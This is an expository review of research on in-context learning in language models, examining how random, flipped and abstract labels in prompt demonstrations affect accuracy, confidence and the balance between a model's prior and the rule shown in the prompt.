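- **Number of demonstrations.** Sensitivity, the effect ratio and gold-label accuracy all rose as k went from 1 to 16. The roughly constant gap in the original experiment came, for classification, from MetaICL alone.
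- **Template wording.** A verbose template such as "Is the following review positive or negative?" reduced sensitivity without lowering accuracy. This makes sense, because the question already identifies the task and the model has less to infer from the labels.
- **Calibration.** A 2021 method called Calibrate Before Use estimates how strongly a model favours each label whatever the input, and corrects for it. It reduced sensitivity and generally improved accuracy, most clearly for GPT-NeoX.
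- **Model size.** In a test on six datasets with five models from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters, sensitivity rose up to GPT-J's 6 billion and then levelled off. Gold-label accuracy continued to rise. The largest model, GPT-3, had only one run.

Larger models were not less sensitive to wrong labels, at least up to 6 billion parameters. The researchers had reasoned that they might be, because they have more prior knowledge to rely on. But a larger model also gains more from correct demonstrations, so its performance can fall further when the demonstrations are wrong.

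### The same examples used for ordinary training

*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a baseline for judging whether a slope of 0.3 is large, by comparing in-context learning with supervised learning. It used the same 16 labelled examples both as demonstrations in a prompt and as training data for adjusting the same model's weights. The experiments covered three models and six datasets, with between 0% and 100% of the labels corrupted. Each corrupted label had an equal chance of becoming any of the wrong labels.

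The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the datasets. The slopes are negative because here the horizontal axis is the share of wrong labels.

| Model and method | 0% wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 28.9 | −0.174 |
| GPT-2 Large, in context | 37.9 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | −0.094 |
| GPT-2 XL, trained | 45.6 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 28.0 | −0.165 |
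| GPT-2 XL, in context | 40.0 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 33.5 | −0.080 |
| GPT-J, trained | 44.8 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 30.5 | 25.4 | −0.198 |
| GPT-J, in context | 47.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 29.4 | −0.187 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less sensitive to wrong labels than supervised learning. That is true of all three models, but the two smaller ones also did worse in context when every label was correct, so their scores had less room to fall. GPT-J did slightly better in context than with supervised learning, and its scores fell at almost the same rate under both methods as the share of wrong labels rose. With up to 75% wrong labels, its scores under the two methods are hard to tell apart.

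The methods differ more when every label is wrong, especially on the three datasets with more than two classes. On those datasets, GPT-J's score fell from 42.4 to 12.4 after training but only from 40.6 to 20.9 in context. As with flipped labels, a learner that followed the wrong labels would score below chance. The smaller fall in context therefore fits the idea that the prior still biases the model towards the right answer.

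The supervised baseline in this comparison is weak. On the two-class datasets, GPT-J trained on 16 correctly labeled examples reached a macro-F1 of only 47.2, lower than random guessing would score on balanced classes. Supervised learning usually has far more data, and the study does not show how the two methods would compare with more training examples.

The researchers also varied how unevenly the classes appeared among the examples. With the most uneven mix, GPT-J scored 45.9 in context and 35.3 after training, compared with about 50 for both with the most even mix. They conclude that imbalance matters little for in-context learning, which seems to conflict with the effect of label frequencies on the hate-speech datasets above. But the scores varied widely between draws (the standard deviation for GPT-J in context was 17 points), so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

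### Models with no prior to fall back on

Researchers can rule out task recognition by training a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch on invented tasks. If every prompt follows a new rule, the model can infer that rule only from the demonstrations.

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on prompts that each contained 32 labelled points in 16 dimensions, drawn from two overlapping clouds. The task was to identify which cloud a new point came from, and the clouds' positions changed with every prompt. The model reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a method given the clouds' exact positions. With shuffled labels, its accuracy was 49.6%, about chance.

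The model with shuffled labels also scored only 49.8% in training, so the researchers must have shuffled the labels throughout training. That model never had a chance to learn how to use them. The result shows that the task is impossible without the pairing between inputs and labels, as expected when each prompt has a new rule. It does not measure how a model that has learned to use labels reacts when they are wrong at test time.

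The same study also flipped a fraction of the labels during training. Accuracy fell to 70.2% with 10% flipped and to 53.3% with 20% flipped. Flipping 20% of 32 labels still leaves about 26 correct, which is ample evidence of the rule, so the network probably failed to learn the general skill from noisy training prompts. The accuracy at 10% has a margin of about 12 points over three runs, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others did not.

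Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, found more tolerance in a test with numerical labels. They trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression. Each prompt uses a hidden list of 20 weights w, and each label is the weighted sum w·x of the 20 numbers in the input x. The model must predict the label for a new input. They then added random noise to the labels in the prompt and compared the model's answer with the noise-free value.

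The model performed about as well as it did without noise when the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation below roughly 0.45. This is about a tenth of the labels' own standard deviation (√20, or about 4.5), a mild disturbance compared with flipping a label. The threshold was lower, at 0.23, for multiplicative noise, which changes each label by a random percentage. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model handles unfamiliar kinds of noise poorly. But 23% of a typical label is about 1.0, so the model tolerated more multiplicative noise than Gaussian noise in absolute terms.

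They also trained models on noisy labels. When the noise at test time was large, these models did better than models trained on clean labels, and only the smallest network did noticeably worse on clean prompts as a result. It is unclear why training noise helped here but ruined training for Chaudhry and Gadkari, though a small shift in a number destroys much less information than a flipped label.

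There is a simple reason why a model can tolerate some flipped labels. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, studied a stripped-down model with a single learned matrix W. Each input is the centre of its class plus noise, with one class centred on μ and the other on −μ. Labels are +1 or −1. The model averages the labelled inputs,

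μ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

and classifies a new point x by the sign of μ̂ᵀWx. A correctly labelled example contributes μ to this average, and a flipped one contributes −μ. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, the average is (1 − 2ε)μ plus noise. With 20% flipped it shrinks to 0.6μ, which still points the right way. At 50% it vanishes.

In their experiments with 20 examples per prompt, the model classified new points perfectly with 20% of the labels flipped, as long as the classes were far enough apart. It also reproduced the wrong labels when asked to classify the examples in the prompt. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, had proved that a simplified transformer can do both at once. Memorising noise without harming new predictions is called benign overfitting.

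Chandrupatla and colleagues also report that the model generalises well even with 40% of the labels flipped, which is harder to accept. With 20 examples and independent flips, more than half of the labels are wrong in about 13% of prompts, and exactly half are wrong in another 12%. When more than half are wrong, the labels fit the opposite rule better, and nothing in the prompt shows this. Even an ideal method could therefore classify only about 81% of new points correctly. A much higher score would suggest that the validation prompts had fewer flipped labels than intended. Accuracy on the training prompts did stay below 100% at this noise level.

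### Shuffled labels and other controls in vision-language models

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a model's prior against its demonstrations by editing photographs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Shown a peacock with three legs, for example, a model often answers that it has two. With 16 correct demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) improved by 27.2 points on edited images but only 2.9 on unedited ones.

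To check that the models used the answers in the demonstrations, Wang and colleagues shuffled those answers, this time in simple scenes with coloured shapes and similar objects. With 32 shuffled demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 57.5%, far below its zero-shot score of 81.1%. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 63.4%, almost the same as its zero-shot score of 63.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models barely use the content of the demonstrations, so calling the small model more robust would be misleading. Barely using the content would protect a model from wrong labels but also stop it from learning much from correct ones.

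The study also examined what else in a demonstration helps. In the following tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL counted animals' legs after seeing 16 demonstrations of various kinds.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting legs | 54.4% |
| Counting legs, with the question text removed throughout | 38.9% |
| Counting legs, with blank images | 28.4% |
| Counting flat shapes | 43.5% |
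| Naming the colour of animals | 34.6% |
| Naming the shape of traffic signs | 25.2% |
| Naming the colour of flat shapes | 20.2% |

The flat-shape counting examples, which the researchers call "unrelated", share the task and differ only in their images. They gave about half of the full benefit, so a good part of the gain came from prompting the model to count what it saw. Most demonstrations of other tasks lowered accuracy below the zero-shot score, so extra length and a consistent question-and-answer format were not enough to help. The sizes of these differences are less certain, because accuracy on leg counting varied by about 15 points between sets of demonstrations in the study's main runs.

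## Flipped labels and meaningless labels

When random labels lower a model's accuracy on a two-class task to 50%, the model may have looked for a rule in the demonstrations and found none, or the labels may have confused it. Flipped labels help distinguish these explanations, because a confused model still scores near 50%, while a model that applies the reversed rule scores below 50%.

Flipped labels also have a larger effect. Suppose a model answers a share a of balanced two-class questions correctly with gold labels. When the labels change, it follows the demonstrations on a share q of the questions and its prior on the rest, with equal skill either way. Following random labels amounts to guessing. The expected accuracy is then

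random labels: (1 − q)a + q/2 = a − q(a − ½)

flipped labels: (1 − q)a + q(1 − a) = a − 2q(a − ½).

Flipping every label therefore lowers accuracy by twice as much as randomizing the labels. If a is 90% and q is 50%, the model scores 70% with random labels and 50% with flipped ones.

A model can score below 50% without having learned a rule. Liu's single-label prompts also pushed accuracy far below chance, because the models copied the label they saw and every test item came from the class whose label was missing. Adding one correctly labelled demonstration just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but adding it at the start of the prompt had no effect. A model inferring a rule should have given the demonstration some weight in either position. Copying a single label gives 50% overall if the test questions are evenly split between the classes and the researcher chooses the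 demonstrations without regard to the question.

### Five model families in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. These models all date from 2022 or earlier. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, redrawn for every question, and the researchers used 100 test questions from each dataset. The flipped-label test used six two-class datasets, so each average covers about 600 questions and has a sampling error of roughly two percentage points.

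With all labels flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. By the formula above, the model followed the flipped demonstrations on most questions, about 84% if it used its prior on the rest, or about 68% if it guessed on the rest.

Even the largest version of GPT-3 stopped at about 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 can set its prior aside but cannot override it. This limit probably depends on the task, since GPT-3 learned to label sports as animals almost without error in Frieda Rong's 2021 test.

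The study's main conclusion is that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Wei and colleagues count every GPT-3 model as "small", even the one with 175 billion parameters, because none of them reverses its answers. This makes the link between size and reversal partly true by definition. They also did not know the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, and assumed an order. PaLM offers the cleanest comparison, since its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters share the same training data and procedure. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with all labels flipped, whereas the small models in the study often stayed at or above chance.

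The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the models had no prior to override. This lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones, and extra demonstrations helped large models more.

On some datasets, accuracy rose abruptly with model size. With eight demonstrations per class, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance on the inference dataset RTE, while the largest was well above it. Two of the three Codex models were near chance on both RTE and the hate-speech dataset ETHOS, while the third exceeded 80%. But even small models could beat guessing on four other datasets, including the film reviews of SST-2. So performance depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart as well as on model size.

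Replacing the usual labels with "foo" and "bar" does not change how the inputs are grouped, so a model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to learn two new names. Wei and colleagues therefore added a linear classification test, where the label depends on a weighted sum of the input numbers. Large enough models could do this too. This result is better evidence that a model can learn a rule from a prompt, because knowing what words mean does not help with the task.

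### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Flan-PaLM is PaLM with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter one. But with all labels flipped, Flan-PaLM never fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning thus made the models better at learning new names for classes but less likely to give a familiar label the opposite meaning. A plausible reason is that the training tasks used labels in their ordinary sense, so models did well by relying on it.

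This finding may not hold for every instruction-tuned model. The most striking reversal in the study came from text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model that was itself trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT models with GPT-3 because they could not establish that instruction tuning was the only difference.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters from a pool of about 30,000, so the model could work out the answer only from the demonstrations. Each training prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. The training was short, taking about 16 minutes per thousand steps on 64 chips for the smallest model.

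The next table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning on eleven datasets that the models had not trained on, with four demonstrations per class. The unrelated labels were also new to the models. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Flan-PaLM model | Usual labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, with instructions | Unrelated labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
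| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The gains were much larger with unrelated labels. The smallest model got worse with the usual labels and instructions, perhaps because the training had weakened a prior that was useful there.

In the flipped-label test, Wei, Hou and colleagues flipped both the labels in the demonstrations and the answers to the test questions, so a high score means the model follows the demonstrations. In the earlier study, a high score meant the opposite. Symbol tuning raised the score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion-parameter model and 34.0 for the largest, although the training included no flipped labels.

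The scores started far below chance, and even after these gains the averages were not significantly above it. On a few datasets, such as one for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the symbol-tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels. The paper describes symbol tuning as restoring an ability that instruction tuning had removed. But the original PaLM models scored about the same as the symbol-tuned ones or worse, so they also did no better than chance on average. In the earlier study, PaLM's accuracy on the true labels fell to 31%, which means it gave the flipped label 69% of the time. That study used 16 demonstrations per class instead of four, which may explain much of the difference, though the datasets also differed.

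### Separating task recognition from task learning

Pan and colleagues used three kinds of label to measure the two abilities separately. Their "random" condition leaves only task recognition, because the pairs contain no rule to learn. Their "abstract" condition replaces the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, so the model has to learn what each one stands for. The "gold" condition allows both. They tested GPT-3 and the open LLaMA and OPT model families on 16 classification datasets.

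With random labels, average accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with gold ones.

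The results for a dataset of hateful and harmless tweets show the pattern in the largest and smallest GPT-3 models:

| Model | Demonstrations | Random | Abstract | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 8 | 56% | 55% | 59% |
| 175 billion | 16 | 56% | 60% | 64% |
| 175 billion | 32 | 57% | 64% | 66% |
| 350 million | 8 | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| 350 million | 16 | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| 350 million | 32 | 48% | 52% | 53% |

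Going from 8 to 32 demonstrations raised the large model's score by nine points with abstract labels and by one point with random labels. The small model gained almost nothing from abstract labels. Pan and colleagues used only 150 test questions per dataset for GPT-3, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, and the averages over all 16 datasets are better evidence.

Models sometimes score higher with abstract labels than with gold ones. On tweets about atheism, the largest GPT-3 model with 32 demonstrations scored 51% with abstract labels, 37% with gold labels and 29% with random ones. The ordinary meaning of the gold labels may have misled the model about what the dataset counts as a stance. A simpler explanation may also apply: abstract labels, unlike random ones, keep the class frequencies, so the model may just have given the most common symbol more often, a problem also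 seen with the hate-speech datasets.

Pan and colleagues also used worded templates such as "Is this hate speech?" with gold and random labels, but minimal ones with abstract labels. A model can identify the task from a worded question alone, so some of the accuracy with random labels may come from the template rather than the demonstrations. A zero-shot baseline with the same template would control for this effect, whereas a comparison with guessing does not.

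The researchers question the distinction itself. A model may match the demonstrations to a concept it already has, such as sentiment, and then learn only which symbol stands for which class. They concede that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Their results are consistent with this idea, since accuracy with abstract labels rose more steeply for sentiment than for natural language inference, where the concept is harder to apply.

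Some evidence from inside the models suggests that the two abilities are distinct. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, in models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. Some heads mainly steer the output towards the set of possible labels, and largely different ones favour the correct label within that set. Their definition of task recognition is narrower than the one above, because it covers identifying the possible labels but not using the prior to choose among them. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse where competition was stronger.

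### A measure that is always zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar asks whether small models can override the meaning of a label. The study covers eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight datasets, with up to eight demonstrations and an instruction that names the task. Its key measure, the "semantic override rate", is the share of predictions that equal both the true label y and the flipped label φ(y). No prediction p can do this:

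If p = y and p = φ(y), then φ(y) = y.

But φ changes every label, so φ(y) ≠ y.

Krishna Kumar reports a rate of exactly zero for every model and dataset. The definition makes the rate zero whether a model follows the flipped labels perfectly or ignores them, yet Krishna Kumar treats the result as decisive evidence that small models cannot learn the flipped rule.

In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw eight flipped demonstrations and gave the flipped label for 52.6% of the SST-2 reviews and 51.6% of the longer film reviews in IMDB. With gold labels, it was right on more than 92% of both. So the flipped demonstrations cancelled the model's prior without reversing it. The formula at the start of this section implies that the model followed the flipped rule on about 53% of SST-2 questions if it used its prior on the rest, but on only about 6% if it guessed. A score this close to 50% is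 not enough to determine how much of the rule the model learned.

The figure of 52% belongs to one model, and others behaved differently. The table gives accuracy on the true SST-2 labels.

| Model | Zero-shot | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | 8 gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 92.5 |
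| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.9 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 93.1 |

Accuracy fell to 37.4% for Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, so by the same reasoning it followed the flipped rule on at least 30% of the questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell to 37.0% on IMDB. These small models partly reversed their answers, contrary to the paper's conclusion. For most models in the table, accuracy was still falling steeply between four and eight demonstrations, so more demonstrations might have reversed more of their answers.

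Gemma-3-1B provides an example of task recognition. A single demonstration with the wrong label raised its accuracy from 48.9% to 84.0%, presumably because it showed the model how to answer. Adding more flipped demonstrations then lowered its accuracy.

Results from the two Llama models also agree with the earlier comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM on instruction tuning, though the Llama models are much smaller than the ones that showed reversal there. With eight flipped demonstrations, the base model had lower accuracy than the instruction-tuned model on four of the five two-class datasets, which means it followed the flipped labels more often. The largest gap was on ETHOS, where the base model scored 34.6% and the instruction-tuned model 53.7%. The exception was MRPC, a paraphrase dataset.

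With more than two classes, flipped labels can lower a model's accuracy without teaching it to follow them. On AG News, which has four topics, flipping the labels lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.6% to 43.9%. But only 20.8% of its answers matched the flipped label, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and about 35% matched neither the true label nor the flipped one.

### Scale and longer prompts

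The claim that only large models can override a prior now looks too strong. Llama-3.1-8B, which is less than a twentieth the size of the largest GPT-3 model, partly reversed its answers after eight demonstrations. Size may still help within a family, as it did for PaLM, but in the Gemma family the 4-billion-parameter model resisted flipped labels more than either the smaller or the larger one. The number of demonstrations, the dataset and instruction tuning also affect the result. None of the studies in this section tested flipped labels on the frontier models of 2026, so they don't show how readily those models override a prior.

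Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, also found larger Llama models more sensitive to wrong labels. They explain this with a simplified transformer trained on linear regression, where the inputs vary along several independent directions. The size of the model is the number r of directions that it can use, and the best small model keeps those with the greatest variance. If the M labels in a prompt contain random noise of variance σ², the resulting error in the prediction has variance

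(σ²/M)(v₁²λ₁² + … + vᵣ²λᵣ²),

where λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i and vᵢ is the model's weight on it. Each extra direction adds a positive term, so a larger model picks up more noise.

This explains sensitivity to random errors, but not how a model overrides a prior. The simplified model's prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, whatever the model's size. Its training tasks also include every rule and its opposite equally often, so it has no prior to override.

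Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some were state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. When the labels were flipped in both the demonstrations and the test answers, every model beat its zero-shot score, and the gains tended to grow as the number of demonstrations rose to 32. The researchers conclude that all seven can learn associations that contradict their training.

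Their baseline makes this result less conclusive than it appears. A model that answers 70% of ordinary two-class questions correctly would score 30% when the answers are flipped, so switching to random guessing would raise its score by 20 points. The result does show that demonstrations can weaken a very small model's prior, but the final score would have to exceed chance to show that they can reverse it.

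Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, examined the effect of lengthening a prompt. They permuted the three labels of the financial-news dataset, a task Agarwal and colleagues had used in 2024 to study prompts with many demonstrations. The model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the flipped labels than to change its answers in the study's main yes-or-no tasks.

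They describe the change with an equation for the odds of the flipped rule against the usual one after N demonstrations:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's initial preference, which is negative when it favours the usual rule, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly additional demonstrations lose their effect. The two rules become equally likely when N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, a prior twice as strong would take four times as many demonstrations to overcome. The equation also predicts that the probability of the flipped rule rises slowly at first and then sharply near the crossing point. Its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data, which included runs where the researchers had also altered the model's internal activations.

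In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that accuracy on flipped labels levelled off below accuracy on ordinary ones, even in the longest prompts their models could take. They therefore disagree with this account's implication that enough demonstrations would eventually overcome any prior.

Retraining can help when prompting fails to make a model follow flipped labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a test in which the model had to answer "No" where "Yes" was correct, and the reverse. Prompting alone did very badly. Adjusting the model's weights on examples worked much better, especially when the training prompts also contained demonstrations. With fewer than ten examples, though, retraining without demonstrations beat prompting partly because the retrained model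 was close to guessing, which scores higher on flipped answers than solving the problem correctly and giving the usual "Yes" or "No".

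## What probabilities and inner layers show when accuracy does not move

Suppose a model gives the correct label, "positive", a probability of 95% after correctly labelled demonstrations and 60% after randomly labelled ones. Accuracy stays the same because "positive" is the more probable label both times, but two other measures show the drop in confidence.

The log likelihood of a prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Researchers average it over the test questions. In the example, the log likelihood falls from ln 0.95 = −0.05 to ln 0.60 = −0.51. Guessing evenly between two labels gives −0.69. A confident mistake scores much lower, with a model that gives the correct label a probability of only 5% getting −3.00.

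Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels, whichever one is correct:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

With two labels, entropy runs from 0 (certainty) to 0.69 (an even split). In the example, it rises from 0.20 to 0.67. A model can have low entropy and still be wrong.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth used both measures in their 2023 study of label relationships, revised in 2024. They tested ten models from the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine classification datasets. They compared the models with an idealised learner that uses the labels, can learn any rule from enough examples, and gives every example equal weight. They based three hypotheses on this comparison and rejected all three.

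| Hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|
| Predictions do not depend on which label goes with which input | Random labels, and a task the models cannot know |
| Demonstrations can overcome the model's prior | Flipped labels |
| The model treats all the demonstrations equally | A rule that changes partway through the prompt |

### Every prompt length in one pass

A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in its input, although users normally need only the last ones. In a prompt with N demonstrations, the prediction just before the first label is therefore a zero-shot prediction, the one before the second label is a 1-shot prediction, and so on. A single pass gives

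P(y₁ | x₁), P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂), …, P(y_N | x₁, y₁, …, x_N).

Each demonstration therefore also serves as a test question, with the earlier demonstrations as its examples. Kossen and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the task's labels to add up to 1. If a label had several tokens, they used only the first.

This let them test every number of demonstrations up to the models' input limit without extra computation. Llama-2 could fit 140 demonstrations from the SST-2 film reviews but only 28 from RTE, whose texts are longer. They averaged over 500 sets of demonstrations for random labels and 100 for flipped labels. Each set supplies one test question per prompt length, so the accuracies have standard errors of about 2 points for random labels and up to 9 for flipped labels.

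### Random labels lower confidence first

The random labels came from each task's training set, so on average they kept its class frequencies. This avoids most of the frequency problem in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. The next table shows the effect of random labels on SST-2 at the longest prompt each model could take (67 demonstrations for Falcon and 140 for Llama-2).

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in log likelihood | Rise in entropy |
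|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 3.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 6.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Falcon-40B | 20.2 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.4 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-13B | 19.8 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-70B | 34.8 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Log likelihood is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. For Falcon-7B-Instruct, accuracy falls by less than three times its standard error, while log likelihood falls by about thirteen times its standard error. Across the nine datasets, wherever a model did better than guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood significantly.

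The entropy figures show how unsure the models became. Because entropy cannot be negative, Llama-2-70B must have had an average entropy of at least 0.56 with random labels. This corresponds to giving the favoured label a probability of about 75% or less on average.

Accuracy does change in the table, at least for Llama-2, so the best example of steady accuracy comes from a further test in which Kossen and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. With 20% of the labels randomised, the log likelihood of Llama-2-70B on SST-2 had already clearly fallen, while accuracy stayed roughly constant until 60% were randomised.

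About half of the random labels on a two-class task are correct by chance, so only about 10% and 30% of the labels in these prompts were wrong. A model that had learned both the rule and the error rate would give the correct next label a probability of 90% in the first case and 70% in the second, for log likelihoods of −0.11 and −0.36, and its accuracy would still be perfect. The lower confidence shows that the model's predictions depend on the labels, but it may be a sensible forecast that the next label could be wrong rather than a sign that the model has lost the rule.

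### A task built from private messages

A model can depend on the labels without learning a new rule from them. To test for learning, Kossen and colleagues needed a rule that no model could have encountered in training, so they used Slack messages that two of them had exchanged. The task was to identify which of the two wrote each message.

They took the last 151 messages and removed 42, such as web links and meeting notes. This left 58 messages from one author and 51 from the other, so always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time. They cut messages off at 200 characters, and the median length was 68. One full message is "The vacation is 16 days!"

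Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than guessing. The Llama-2 models improved with more demonstrations, and the larger Llama-2 models did better. A model may well have learned in training what authorship identification is, but it cannot have learned there how these two people write to each other.

The dataset is small and has one possible leak. The labels were the authors' first names, and some messages contain a name, as in a greeting. A message that greets one author probably comes from the other, so a model could guess the label without any demonstrations. But when the researchers swapped the two names in the labels, which would make this clue misleading, accuracy hardly changed. The clue therefore cannot explain much of the result. This experiment is the study's best evidence that models learn an input-label mapping from a prompt.

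### Flipped labels, partly learned

In the flipped-label test, Kossen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the flipped label. Large models did much better than guessing, so they had learned the reversed rule to some extent. The table shows how many points their accuracy dropped from ordinary to flipped labels, again at the longest prompt length.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Extra entropy, 70B |
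|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 34 | 14 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Hate speech | 26 | 18 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Subjective or objective | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Financial news | 15 | 12 | 13 | 0.40 |
| AG News (topics) | 47 | 37 | 51 | 1.00 |

On the first three datasets, Llama-2-70B had almost the same accuracy with flipped labels as with ordinary ones. The entropy column shows that it was less certain with flipped labels, even after 140 demonstrations on SST-2, so accuracy alone overstates how fully the model had adopted the new rule. On AG News, it clearly had not adopted the rule well.

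Since the curves had levelled off, the researchers conclude that the prior has a lasting effect that demonstrations cannot overcome. That conclusion is fair for these models, whose input limits were 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, but it is less certain to hold in general. Liu cites 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues in which much longer prompts overcame biases from training.

An instruction before the demonstrations explaining that the labels were flipped, for example that negative means positive and positive means negative, raised performance when there were few demonstrations, sometimes with a dip afterwards. It made no difference in long prompts. With "A" and "B" as labels, the models learned more slowly than with ordinary labels but faster than with flipped ones. It didn't matter which letter stood for which class, as one would expect if the models had no prior association between the letters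 and the classes.

### Labels near the question count for more

The third test changed the labelling rule within the prompt. One version gave N ordinary labels and then N flipped ones, another reversed this order, and the last alternated between the two. After 2N demonstrations, all three prompts contained the same amount of evidence for each rule, so an idealised learner would treat them alike.

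The models leaned towards whichever rule came last, flipped or ordinary. This held for almost every combination of model and dataset tested. Llama-2-70B at first seemed to be an exception on hate speech, but a clear difference appeared when the rule changed after 30 demonstrations instead of 10 or 20.

Gao and Gao found a likely source of this bias in Qwen3-4B. The attention heads that look up labels in the demonstrations favour the last label over the first by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3 (0.5 to 0.85 on a natural-log scale). Other heads work against the last label, and removing 24 of them left the model biased towards it.

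Position also matters when a single demonstration is wrong. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used two tasks that models could do only with demonstrations: working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, and translating made-up words. Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, depending on the model, the task and the position of the error. Accuracy still fell when the other seven demonstrations were correct.

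Of the arithmetic answers that the error changed from right to wrong in Qwen3-4B, 81% followed the corrupted operation. So the model was applying the minority rule rather than making arbitrary mistakes. Single errors did little harm in the SST-2 test with partly random labels, presumably because Llama-2-70B had a prior about film reviews and far more demonstrations.

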